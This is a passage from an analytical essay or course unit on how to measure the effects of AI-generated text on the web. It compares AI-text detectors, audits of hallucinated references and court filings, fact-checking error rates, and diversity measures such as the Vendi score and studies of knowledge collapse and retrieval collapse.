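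The recent fall may not be real, because the researchers' method now misses some AI-written sites. In September 2026 they built 67 new sites with Wix, a commercial website builder, and the method missed all of them, although it had detected nearly all the sites they built with Wix in April 2025. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models. A commercial detector from Pangram detected all the new Wix sites, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. The researchers therefore treat their figures as lower bounds, and little can be inferred from the trend since mid-2025.

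The researchers entered 10,000 how-to questions into Bing during 2025. For 43.8 per cent of them, the first ten results included at least one site that was mostly AI-generated, and such sites ranked only slightly lower than others. Many of these sites were not new. CGS.org, for example, belonged to a non-profit centre for the study of government in the 1990s and later hosted generic articles on subjects from the weather to tattoos.

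Money seems to explain much of this. In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6 per cent of the mostly generated sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 59.9 per cent of the others. The mostly generated sites were less likely to ask readers to subscribe or donate (3.1 against 8.6 per cent), which suggests that they earn from people who visit once and don't return. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and had published over 290,000 posts on subjects such as recipes and the home. Each site attributed all its articles to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait.

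Content farms are only part of the total, since plumbers, heating contractors and clinics also use models to write the text on their sites. A plumber who orders ten pages about his own services may well read them before they go online, and he is well placed to notice mistakes. His site can be classified as mostly generated even if he read every page before publishing it.

### What detectors can tell about revision

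Some detectors score the degree of AI involvement in a text. EditLens, from the same family of detectors as Open Pangram, learned from pairs of texts, each a human original and a version that a model had edited. It was trained to estimate a numerical measure of the distance between the two versions from the edited one alone. A high score therefore means that a text resembles writing that a model changed a great deal. The score does not directly measure how much a person revised a model's draft.

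*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* compares two versions of EditLens with a much simpler program that uses 14 measurable features of style, such as sentence length, the variety of words and the share of long words. The researchers collected human texts from Wikipedia, Reddit and other sources, had eight models write new texts of the same kinds, and had three models edit the human texts in response to 31 requests. The table shows how often each program told two kinds of text apart. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

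| Kinds of text to tell apart | Simple classifier | EditLens (smaller) | EditLens (larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-edited and AI-generated | 93.2% | 65.8% | 77.6% |
| Human and AI-edited | 69.8% | 87.8% | 93.1% |
| Human and AI-generated | 93.4% | 92.8% | 98.7% |

EditLens is good at detecting that a model was involved, but the simple classifier is better at telling whether the model edited a text or wrote it. EditLens does badly at this because heavy editing raises its score towards the level of generated text. The larger version of EditLens correctly classified 99.8 per cent of texts as edited when the model had changed at most a fifth of the words, but only 40.5 per cent when it had changed at least four-fifths. The simple classifier stayed above 91 per cent at every level of editing. This difference matters a lot for enforcing Amazon's rule, which treats a text the author wrote herself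 as AI-assisted however much a model refined it.

If anything, the comparison favoured EditLens, because the researchers chose its cut-off scores using the test texts. The simple classifier's success may not last, though. It distinguished most models' writing from human writing more than 92 per cent of the time, but the rate was only 79 per cent for the largest OpenAI model in the main experiment and about the same for GPT-5.4-mini. More importantly for this unit, the study includes no generated text that a person later revised. It compares text that a model edited with text that a model wrote, but counting unrevised generation requires knowing what a person did after the model had finished.

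*MixDetect* comes closer to this question. It estimates, for each word in a text, the probability that AI changed it and how large the change was. Averaging these estimates over the whole text gives the breadth of editing, *Q*, and its strength, *M*, which are multiplied to give the total, *S* = *QM*. The total is 0.2 both when a model lightly changed 80 per cent of the words, with an average strength of 0.25, and when it completely replaced 20 per cent of them, with a strength of 1. EditLens would give either text a single score, while *MixDetect* can use *Q* and *M* to distinguish broad, light polishing from a few new paragraphs.

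The researchers also tested generated text that people had revised. When professional writers edited it, the score fell in 96.8 per cent of cases, and it fell further the more they changed. In another set of texts, edited by experts, it fell in only 66.5 per cent. When people edited human writing, the score hardly moved. Software can therefore often detect that a person has thoroughly rewritten a model's draft, but not reliably enough to judge a single article. The researchers say that the program can't establish authorship with certainty and should not be the sole basis for serious decisions about individuals.

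The most valuable revisions can be tiny. Suppose a pharmacist reads a 500-word generated article and corrects one wrong dose. Even if the changed word goes from fully AI-written to fully human, the article's total falls by only 1/500, assuming the other words' scores stay the same. If she instead deletes a false paragraph, all the remaining words are still the model's. Replacing half the adjectives without checking anything would lower the total far more.

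*Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) instead distinguishes the creator of a text from its editor. Its detector looks for signs of the creator in how the argument is organised and signs of the editor in the wording. It sorts texts into four classes: human writing, generated text, human writing that a model polished, and generated text that a person edited to hide its origin. These classes come close to Amazon's distinction. The EU's exception is harder to match because a person can review a text without editing it.

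A detector that analyses only the wording cannot determine whether a person has reviewed a text. If a doctor spends an hour checking a generated article and leaves it unchanged, the detector must give it the same score as an identical article that nobody read. Recognising AI text more accurately would not help. The problem is likely to grow as models improve, because their drafts will need fewer corrections and conscientious reviewers will more often leave them unchanged. The machine-readable marks that EU law now requires have the same limitation, because they record that a system generated the text and do not change when a person later checks it.

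Detectors also work unevenly across subjects. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested Pangram's latest commercial detector on text extracted from PDFs of scientific papers. The detector flagged 69.4 per cent of the ordinary prose written by leading models, but only 32.4 per cent of the mathematical proofs. A mathematician can check a generated proof line by line before publishing it, so even a perfect detector would count some carefully reviewed text as generated.

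Leftover chatbot output and publishing volume can be evidence that nobody reviewed a text, but style cannot. On one site that *DeGenTWeb* identified, every car-maintenance guide began with stray formatting code that a chatbot had evidently put before its answer, and anyone who had opened the page would have seen it. If a person had spent ten minutes on each of the 290,000 posts in the group of 18 sites, that would have taken about 48,000 hours, or some 27 years for one full-time editor. Unless the owner employs a large staff, most of those posts must have gone online with little or no checking. This kind of evidence identifies the worst cases well, but it doesn't help identify a site that publishes three unread articles a week.

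### Pages, words and sites

The choice between pages, words and sites matters for this unit too. The group of 18 sites has as many pages as 2,900 sites with 100 pages each. Since the argument about the burden on other people concerns the volume they have to check, a count of sites badly understates how much such an owner adds to it.

Counting only mostly generated sites also overlooks those that are partly generated. Among 34,172 sites with enough dated pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, 14.0 per cent had later pages that looked markedly more machine-written than their earlier ones. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, only about 1 per cent showed such a change. Many of these sites probably still contain too much human writing to count as mostly generated, so the count could leave out a newspaper that fills one section with generated articles no one read before publication.

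Counting words gives longer texts more weight. On one site about employee benefits, the typical post under the same author name shrank from 474 words to 373 after an apparent switch to generated text. If the site had published equal numbers of both kinds, the generated posts would make up half of its pages but only about 44 per cent of its words. One reason to count words is that longer articles usually take longer to check. But a model can easily pad an article, and a short page with one dangerous claim may need more of an expert's time than a long page with none.

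The page seems the best unit for counting text published without human revision, because a person normally reviews an article as a whole and decides whether to publish it. But detection is less reliable on single pages, and *DeGenTWeb* achieves its low error rates by judging 15 pages together. A count of pages is therefore less accurate than a count of sites. With either unit, researchers are counting generated text and inferring that nobody revised it.

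If the purpose is to hold someone responsible, even the site may be too small a unit. Of 2,093 sites with an identifiable advertising account or sales-commission tag, 12.2 per cent shared it with at least one other site in the sample. An owner could stay below a per-site limit by spreading the same articles over more sites.

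## Counting false statements

People who count false statements check the claims in a text and ignore how it was written, because a generated article may be accurate throughout even if nobody read it before publication, and a doctor who checks a draft carefully may still miss a wrong dose.

### The case for counting error

Suppose a parent gives a child too much medicine because a web page gave the wrong dose. She can recognise the harm without knowing anything about language models, and the harm is the same whether a model invented the figure or a pharmacist mistyped it. If the figure is right, the page hasn't misled her, whoever wrote it. The invented advice on drug doses therefore adds a great deal to the count of false statements, but the gardener's translated pruning guide doesn't add to it as long as its instructions are correct.

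Counting false statements also applies one standard to people and machines, which matters because people make many mistakes. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) mentions systematic reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles. Most of these are presumably ordinary slips, such as a wrong year. Wikipedia has a better record, and researchers have often found it about as accurate as traditional encyclopedias, according to Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25*. Counting AI involvement cannot show whether machines do better or worse than people.

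Finally, when a publisher corrects a wrong dose, the number of false statements online falls but the number of AI-involved pages stays the same, so counting those pages gives the publisher no reason to make the correction.

### From a page to an error rate

Researchers measure errors by extracting checkable claims from a sample of texts and judging each one against evidence from outside sources. Suppose a local history page has this sentence: "John Hall designed the town's elegant clock tower, which opened in 1887, cost £900 and is the tallest in the county." A checker drops "elegant", which is an opinion, and splits the rest into four claims.

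| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The tower opened in 1887. | A newspaper of that year reports the opening. | Supported |
| It is the tallest in the county. | A survey lists a taller one. | Refuted |
| It cost £900. | No surviving record gives the cost. | Unverifiable |
| John Hall designed it. | Two local histories name different architects. | Conflicting |

Suppose the whole page has 20 claims, of which 14 are supported, two refuted, three unverifiable and one conflicting. The error rate is 10 per cent if the checker divides the refuted claims by all 20, 12.5 per cent if she leaves out the four she could not settle, and 30 per cent if she counts every claim that lacks support as an error. The first figure covers only proven falsehoods, while the last is closer to what a cautious reader wants to know. A published error rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which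 calculation they used.

### Errors per claim, per page and per reader

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. The table compares two imaginary sites with 100 pages each. It assumes that visitors read whole pages and that popular pages are as accurate as others.

| | Site A (long guides) | Site B (short tips) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per page | 50 | 5 |
| False claims on the whole site | 100 | 25 |
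| Errors per claim | 2% | 5% |
| Errors per page | 1 | 0.25 |
| Page views per month | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Errors read per month | 2,000 | 5,000 |

Site B has more errors per claim and more errors that someone reads, while Site A has more errors per page. The rate per claim is the best guide to how far a reader can trust a given sentence. The rate per page counts against Site A because its pages make more claims. Publishers can manipulate the rate per claim by padding an article with obvious truths, or the rate per page by splitting the article in two. The number of errors read is the closest of the three measures to the harm itself, but outsiders seldom know how many people open a page.

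### Invented references in scientific papers

References are among the easiest claims to check because a cited work either exists or doesn't. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The researchers searched scholarly databases for each title, then tried Google Scholar, and counted the titles they still could not match. Some failures come from ordinary human errors or from the method missing real works, so the researchers used the failure rate before language models came into wide use as a baseline. They treated only the excess as hallucinations, the usual term for plausible but false output from a model.

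| Archive | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate of invented references, but PubMed Central adds more than ten times as many a month. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), which suggests that language models caused much of the increase.

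A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited biomedical papers in the same archive and published the results in *The Lancet*. CIDRAP reports that, among 97.1 million references from January 2023 to February 2026, the team found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. That is one reference in 24,000 and, because each paper has many references, about one paper in 890. The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

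Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many invented references in PubMed Central in one month as Topaz's team found in more than three years. The difference may be partly because Topaz's team could check only references with a digital identifier. That left out over a fifth of the 125.6 million references in the papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), and an invented work may well lack an identifier. Topaz's team also verified individual references, while Zhao and colleagues infer a total from an increase. If authors now cite more obscure but real works than they did before 2022, some of that increase is harmless. The estimated error rate depends heavily on the method, even for the easiest kind of claim.

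Most affected papers have only one or two fabricated references, but a few have many. Topaz's team later audited 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing. *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, reports that 27 of the 619 papers with suspicious references accounted for over a third of those references. Counting papers gives each of these 27 the same weight as a paper with a single suspicious reference.

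Few of these errors disappear later. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When they compared bioRxiv preprints with the versions published in journals, 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references remained. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 per cent of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected. The total number of invented references will therefore keep growing even if authors add fewer each year.

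AI-assisted writing may soon add fewer invented references to the web. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which the newest models almost never cited works that don't exist. Topaz cautions that people also use older models.

### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly number of cases fell from 462 to 435 and then 376 over the first three quarters of the year. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models, and he doesn't think the total is large.

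The database mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it misses errors that no judge noticed or mentioned. It also doesn't count how many filings used AI, so it can't show the error rate. A falling count would mean that the error rate had more than halved if lawyers and litigants used AI in twice as many filings this year, but the rate may not have fallen if judges have stopped remarking on fake cases.

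A falling count of invented cases would not show that other errors are declining. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 such errors. Just over half were citations of cases that don't exist. Another 26 per cent misrepresented real cases, and 20 per cent were false quotations. A clerk can discover an invented case with one search but has to read a real case to discover that it was misrepresented.

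### Wikipedia articles and their sources

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, found the same pattern on Wikipedia. Wiki Education trains new Wikipedia editors, many of them students. It ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram's detector, which flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources.

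Invented sources were the expected problem, but only 7 per cent of the flagged articles contained them. More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification, which means that they cited a real and relevant source for information that wasn't in it. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. A count of fabricated references would have missed most of these failures.

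In the four-way sorting above, a sentence that fails verification is closer to unverifiable than to refuted. It may be true and supported by another source. Wiki Education's figure therefore shows how many articles readers can't rely on, and the share with proven falsehoods may be much smaller. Wiki Education also doesn't report a similar check of the 2,900 articles that the detector passed. New student editors misread sources too, so without that human baseline nobody can say how much of the failure is due to AI.

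*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) does make a comparison, but only of how well editors cited their sources. In English, new articles that a detector flagged had 0.67 footnotes per sentence, compared with 0.97 for all new articles. In Italian, the flagged articles had slightly more footnotes than the rest. However, Wiki Education's results show that a footnote is poor evidence that the source supports the sentence.

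### News sites

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs the best-known count of AI-generated news. By March 2026, it had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" and was finding 300 to 500 more each month (NewsGuard, 2026). One of these sites falsely claimed that Coca-Cola, which does not sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to withdraw its sponsorship of the event over a performer.

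NewsGuard's figure of 3,006 counts sites that publish undisclosed and mostly unrevised AI-generated content. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, lists four criteria for inclusion, none of which concerns accuracy: AI must produce a substantial part of the content, there must be strong evidence that people exercise little oversight, the site must look like the work of human journalists, and it must not clearly disclose its use of AI. A site that publishes accurate AI-generated football results could therefore qualify, while a site on which paid writers invent scandals could not. NewsGuard's examples show that some of the sites it counts publish falsehoods, but not how many do.

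Site counts also vary widely between trackers. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports over 15,000 sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages.

### Vague prose and selective truth

The most obvious way to avoid false statements is to say very little. "Regular pruning at the right time can support the long-term health of your tree" contains almost nothing that a checker could refute. "Prune in February" might be wrong for some trees, but it is far more useful. A content farm could therefore reduce its error rate without helping its readers by instructing its model to be vague.

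Defenders can reply that researchers should also report how much checkable information a text contains, such as the number of supported claims per 100 words. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), a test of AI-written encyclopedia articles, reproduces a related Wikipedia requirement that a "Good Article" cite sources for nearly all content that someone could reasonably challenge. This rules out bold claims without sources but still allows sentences too vague to challenge. I'd concede that an error count alone will miss vague text, because such text wastes a reader's time without giving her a false belief.

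A publisher can also mislead people with true statements. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes the Kalamazoo Beacon, which presents itself as a news outlet in Michigan. All 16 of its stories are about one candidate for Congress. Even if every sentence in them is accurate, a reader who takes the site for ordinary local news gets a distorted view of the election. Checkers could also assess what a site claims about itself, but checking individual sentences will not detect what the site leaves out.

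### A wrong date and a wrong dose

A simple count makes a page with six wrong dates six times as bad as a page with one dose overstated tenfold. The usual remedy is to weight each error by its severity. If a wrong date has a weight of 1 and a wrong dose has a weight of *w*, the second page is worse whenever *w* is more than 6.

The weights matter even when no lives are at stake. If a quarter of medical references contain some error, ordinary mistakes outnumber invented references in PubMed Central by about 90 to one on Zhao and colleagues' figures, and by about 6,000 to one on Topaz's. The rise in fabrication would therefore barely change an unweighted count. Yet a wrong page number wastes a minute of a reader's time, while an invented clinical trial can leave a treatment without the evidence an author claims for it.

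The people who made the errors have an interest in giving them low weights. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose clerk had used an AI tool. The resulting order cited a non-existent decision, quoted invented passages of a statute and relied on declarations from fictitious people. The judge's court called the errors "clerical" and said they did not affect its core legal reasoning. The appeal court disagreed, and in October 2026 it removed the judge from the case.

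Independent experts could set weights for each subject in advance, but they cannot know how a reader will use a page. A wrong boiling point matters much more in a laboratory than in a pub quiz. Publishing separate counts for different kinds of error therefore seems better, because readers who disagree about the weights can apply their own.

### The cost of checking

Estimating an error rate takes less work than checking every claim. If about 5 per cent of claims are false, a random sample of some 460 gives the rate to within two percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Checking them at ten minutes each would take less than 80 hours. Mistakes tend to cluster on the same pages, so a real study would need a larger sample. But sampling works badly for rare errors. If one reference in 24,000 is fabricated, a sample of 460 would almost certainly contain none. Sampling also can't identify which pages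 need correcting.

Software can check far more, and it works fairly well for references. In Topaz's system for biomedical papers, 91 per cent of flags were correct. In the later audit, two experts confirmed 85.8 per cent of a random sample of 400 flagged references. The share can be far lower when the first search is broad. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which examined papers on computing education, could confirm only 30 of its 464 initial candidates as hallucinated. None of these figures measures how many invented references the software missed.

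Claims in ordinary prose are much harder to check. Zhao and colleagues warn that using language models as checkers may add the models' biases to the results. Small error rates in the checker also matter more when false claims are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are false, and a program catches 90 per cent of the false ones but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the true ones. It flags 18 false claims and 98 true ones, so most of the claims it flags are true. As with AI detectors, researchers can correct for such mistakes only if they know the error rates precisely. If they believe this program wrongly flags 11 per cent of true claims, they will estimate that 0.8 per cent of claims are false instead of 2 per cent.

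A less laborious solution is to make authors check their own text. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff remove text that the detector flags and ask the editor to quote the passage in the source that supports each claim. If the editor can do so, the text may return, even if AI wrote it. Only flagged text gets this check, so inaccurate text that the detector doesn't flag can remain. This works because Wikipedia can remove text from its own pages, but nobody can do that across the whole web.

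### When the sources are unreliable

To check a claim, a researcher needs a source that is more reliable than the page under review. An AI-written source is acceptable under this unit if it is accurate, but it may repeat the page's error and appear to confirm it. Techdirt reports that a site called News-USA Today quoted five non-existent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, within two months. A program that searches for one of these names may find the article and classify the expert as real.

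The same danger affects audits of references. Zhao and colleagues accept a reference as real if Google Scholar has a matching record or if several papers cite the same title. They also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but appear in other papers' references. Once enough authors copy an invented reference, the method will accept it, so the measured error rate could fall as the error spreads.

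Checkers can reduce this risk by consulting original records, such as a journal's table of contents or the text of a statute, and by counting pages that copy the same press release as one source. For older facts, they can use pages archived before 2022. For recent events, such as last week's council meeting, they may have only any published minutes and any local news sites.

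## Counting lost variety

A page whose claims are all accurate can still leave readers with less to choose from. Suppose 400 site owners each ask a model for a pruning guide and have a knowledgeable person check the draft. The guides are all accurate, and nearly all recommend pruning apple trees in late winter, because the model usually gives that advice. It is good advice for most trees, but a grower who prunes in summer to restrain an apple tree trained against a wall will have more trouble finding help than if 400 gardeners had each written about their own trees.

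These guides add nothing to a count of false statements or of unrevised pages. A count of AI involvement would include all 400, but it would do so even if they described 400 different methods. Detecting the loss of variety requires measuring the collection as a whole.

Losing variety in advice hurts people with unusual problems most, because the usual advice is least likely to fit them. It also makes agreement less informative. If 400 gardeners independently write guides that recommend late winter, a reader has good reason to believe them, but if the advice in all 400 guides comes from one model, their agreement is little more evidence than a single guide.

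### A harm that no single page carries

Each of Parfit's torturers does the same small harm with each button press, whatever the others do. But a page's effect on variety depends on the other pages. A guide to summer pruning adds variety if almost every other guide is about winter pruning, but reduces it if almost every other guide is also about summer pruning. Nobody can therefore tell whether a page does this kind of harm by inspecting that page alone, and each of the 400 owners can truthfully say that his guide is accurate and useful.

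Variety can also fall even if no pages are removed. Suppose 100 human-written pages cover ten pruning methods equally, and site owners add 50 generated pages that all cover the first method. That method's share of the pages rises from 10 to 40 per cent. Someone who opens a few pages at random will see less variety than before, although a patient reader can still find all ten methods. The harm therefore depends partly on how many readers keep looking.

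### Average similarity and the effective number

One way to measure variety is to ask how similar the texts are on average. Software first turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines a direction in a space with many dimensions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the similarity of texts *i* and *j*, the mean pairwise similarity of *n* texts is

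*S* = [sum of *s*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs] / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

Two collections of texts can have the same average similarity even if only one contains a real alternative. If nine of ten texts are identical and the tenth is unrelated, 36 of the 45 pairs have a similarity of 1 and nine have a similarity of 0, so the mean is 0.8. The mean is also 0.8 if all ten texts differ slightly and every pair has a similarity of 0.8, but then none of them is a real alternative to the rest.

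The other approach sorts texts into categories, such as topics, and calculates the effective number of distinct items. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the categories' shares,

*D* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²)

The sum of squares is the probability that two texts drawn at random (with replacement) belong to the same category. *D* is the number of equally common categories that would give the same probability. Ecologists use a related measure, the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), which gives rare categories more weight. The table applies both measures to four topics.

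| Shares of the four topics | Sum of squares | Effective number, *D* | Entropy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.52 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| 70%, 30%, 0%, 0% | 0.58 | 1.72 | 1.84 |

When one topic takes 70 per cent, all four are still there, but the collection is only about as varied as one with two equal topics. If two of the small topics then disappear and the third takes over their share, *D* falls by 10 per cent and the entropy version by 28 per cent. The entropy version is therefore better for anyone who worries mainly about rare knowledge. In the pruning archive, the 50 added pages halve *D* from 10 to 5.

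Both versions require someone to decide what the categories are. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, remove that requirement. They put the similarities of all *n* texts in a square table, divide every entry by *n* and compute the table's eigenvalues, which describe how much of the collection lies along each of *n* independent directions. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares in the entropy formula:

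Vendi score = exp(−Σ *λ* ln *λ*)

For *n* texts, the Vendi Score is *n* if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. For two texts with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2, so two texts with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.75 distinct texts, and two with a similarity of 0.8 count as 1.38. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds variants that are more sensitive to rare items or to duplicates. The user has to choose how to measure similarity, which determines what kind of variety the score reflects.

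### Content, style and viewpoint

A collection of writing can vary in content (its subjects and claims), style (its wording and form), and viewpoint (the values and interpretations that writers argue from). Each can change without the others. For example, 400 articles on the minimum wage could discuss the same three studies in 400 distinct voices, or they could argue for opposing policies in the same chatbot style.

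Changes in style are the easiest to see. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, split news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in half, had a model complete them, and compared its completions with the human originals. In English, the verb "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of 100,000 model completions and only 16 human ones. Juzek then tracked the 20 words the model overused most in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in the news in 26 of the 34 languages. The average change was a 15.1 per cent rise, while comparison words fell by 4.5 per cent.

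This is good evidence that news writing has moved towards the model's vocabulary, but doesn't establish that articles have become more alike. A rare word that becomes a little more common can add variety. Juzek notes that an earlier study of English news found more of this vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenisation.

On variety of viewpoint, *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that similar output becomes a problem when many people get their information through a few models. Fewer points of view then reach them, and those that do influence which issues they consider important. On this account, a shared style is mostly harmless in a tenancy guide but would matter more in a collection of short stories.

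### Better stories, more alike

*Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), an early and influential experimental study of fiction, reported that stories written with AI ideas were individually better but more similar to one another. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept the help even though it made the collection less varied, which is the structure of a tragedy of the commons.

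*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether different models produce different answers, using 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times. For 79 per cent of the pairings of a model with a request, the average similarity between the model's answers exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river. Site owners who use different chatbots may therefore publish much the same page.

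Two answers to the same request can easily be more similar than a random pair, because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Much, but not all, of the measured similarity thus comes from answering the same request.

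Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label the comparison in each of 750 new metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them. The effective number of comparisons (in the entropy version) was 6.23 when answers offering several metaphors were included, and 1.86 among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor. A website usually publishes one answer rather than several options, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to what ends up online.

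People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Without human answers to the same request, nobody can say whether the models' answers vary less than those of the writers they might replace. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions, so they did not use them as a baseline.

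### Variety over time

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of factual claims rather than of whole answers. They asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 different ways, split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then calculated the entropy version of the effective number for each model and topic. For a fair comparison, they reduced the samples so that each covered a similar proportion of the claims a model would eventually make.

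Newer models generally produced more varied claims than older ones, with the Qwen family as the main exception. This is evidence against the idea that models inevitably become narrower. The most varied model, GPT-5, still averaged only 2,621 effective claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for up to 40 pages from a Google search. Some of those pages were probably AI-generated, since the search took place in January 2026.

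A high variety score can reflect errors, because an invented battle counts as a new claim in an answer about a war. Wright and colleagues found that small models produced more varied claims than large ones, and suggest that large models memorise more. Another possible reason is that small models make more mistakes. The researchers say that diversity should be considered alongside accuracy.

These studies all examine what models write when asked, not how similar pages are across the web. A site owner may ask unusual questions or add her own material, and human-written pages remain online alongside the generated ones.

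### How cheap answers could shrink public knowledge

AI models might lead people to learn less from one another even if the models never improved or deteriorated. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2025) models a community whose members can learn by traditional methods or by a cheaper AI-assisted one. It represents the truth as a distribution in which values near the centre are common and extremes are rare. Traditional learning draws on the whole distribution, but AI-assisted learning returns only what is near the centre. If the distribution were a normal curve and AI covered only values within one standard deviation of the average, it would leave out about 32 per cent of what there is to know.

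Each person chooses the method they expect to benefit them most, but what they learn also adds to public knowledge. Peterson estimates public knowledge from the 100 most recent contributions and measures how far it is from the truth. When AI-assisted learning is 20 per cent cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth than when there is no discount.

Unlike a model, which cannot choose its training data, people can seek out rare knowledge if they think it is worth the effort. In Peterson's simulations, the collapse is milder if people learn quickly how much AI-assisted knowledge is worth, which can offset a larger discount. The collapse is more severe if AI covers only the most obvious ideas. People may still seek out too little rare knowledge, because much of the benefit goes to others.

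The result also depends heavily on the assumption about the 100 most recent contributions. In the model, rare knowledge disappears unless someone keeps renewing it, but a gardener's 2009 account of summer pruning can stay online for decades. The experiments on model collapse draw a similar distinction between replacing data and accumulating it. This analogy supports critics of Peterson's argument only to the extent that people still find the old page. The 2.3 is best read as an illustration because it comes from assumed costs and an assumed distribution.

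A second model leads to a similar conclusion without assuming that AI leaves out rare ideas. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), a person who works something out learns about her own situation and adds a little to what everyone knows. If AI gives her the answer, she may not make the effort. Society's general knowledge could then gradually disappear, according to *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), the Stone Center's summary of the paper.

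*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a model of this kind and objects that the result depends on how strongly people reduce their effort when AI improves, which the model's creators did not measure. It also disputes the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge, but accepts that learning benefits others in ways people tend to ignore when they choose an easier method.

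### When AI systems read their own answers

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Wright and colleagues found that models made more varied claims when given search results, but they warn that this benefit could disappear if AI-generated text came to dominate the retrieved pages. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulates an extreme form of this in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from documents it has retrieved. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, the marketing agency behind the estimate that half of new articles are AI-generated.

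They gave a model real web pages and had it answer a question ten times. They then had it expand one or more answers into online articles, added these to its sources, and asked the question again. For questions that compare named things, such as the best video games, they counted a question as collapsed if all ten answers named exactly the same things. For questions seeking general advice, every pair of answers they sampled had to be paraphrases. The table gives the share of collapsed questions at the start and end for one model, GPT-5.2 Chat.

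| What happens to the sources in each round | Comparisons of named things | General advice |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own articles replace all of them | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| One of its articles replaces one original | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| One of its articles joins a pool, which the system searches | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

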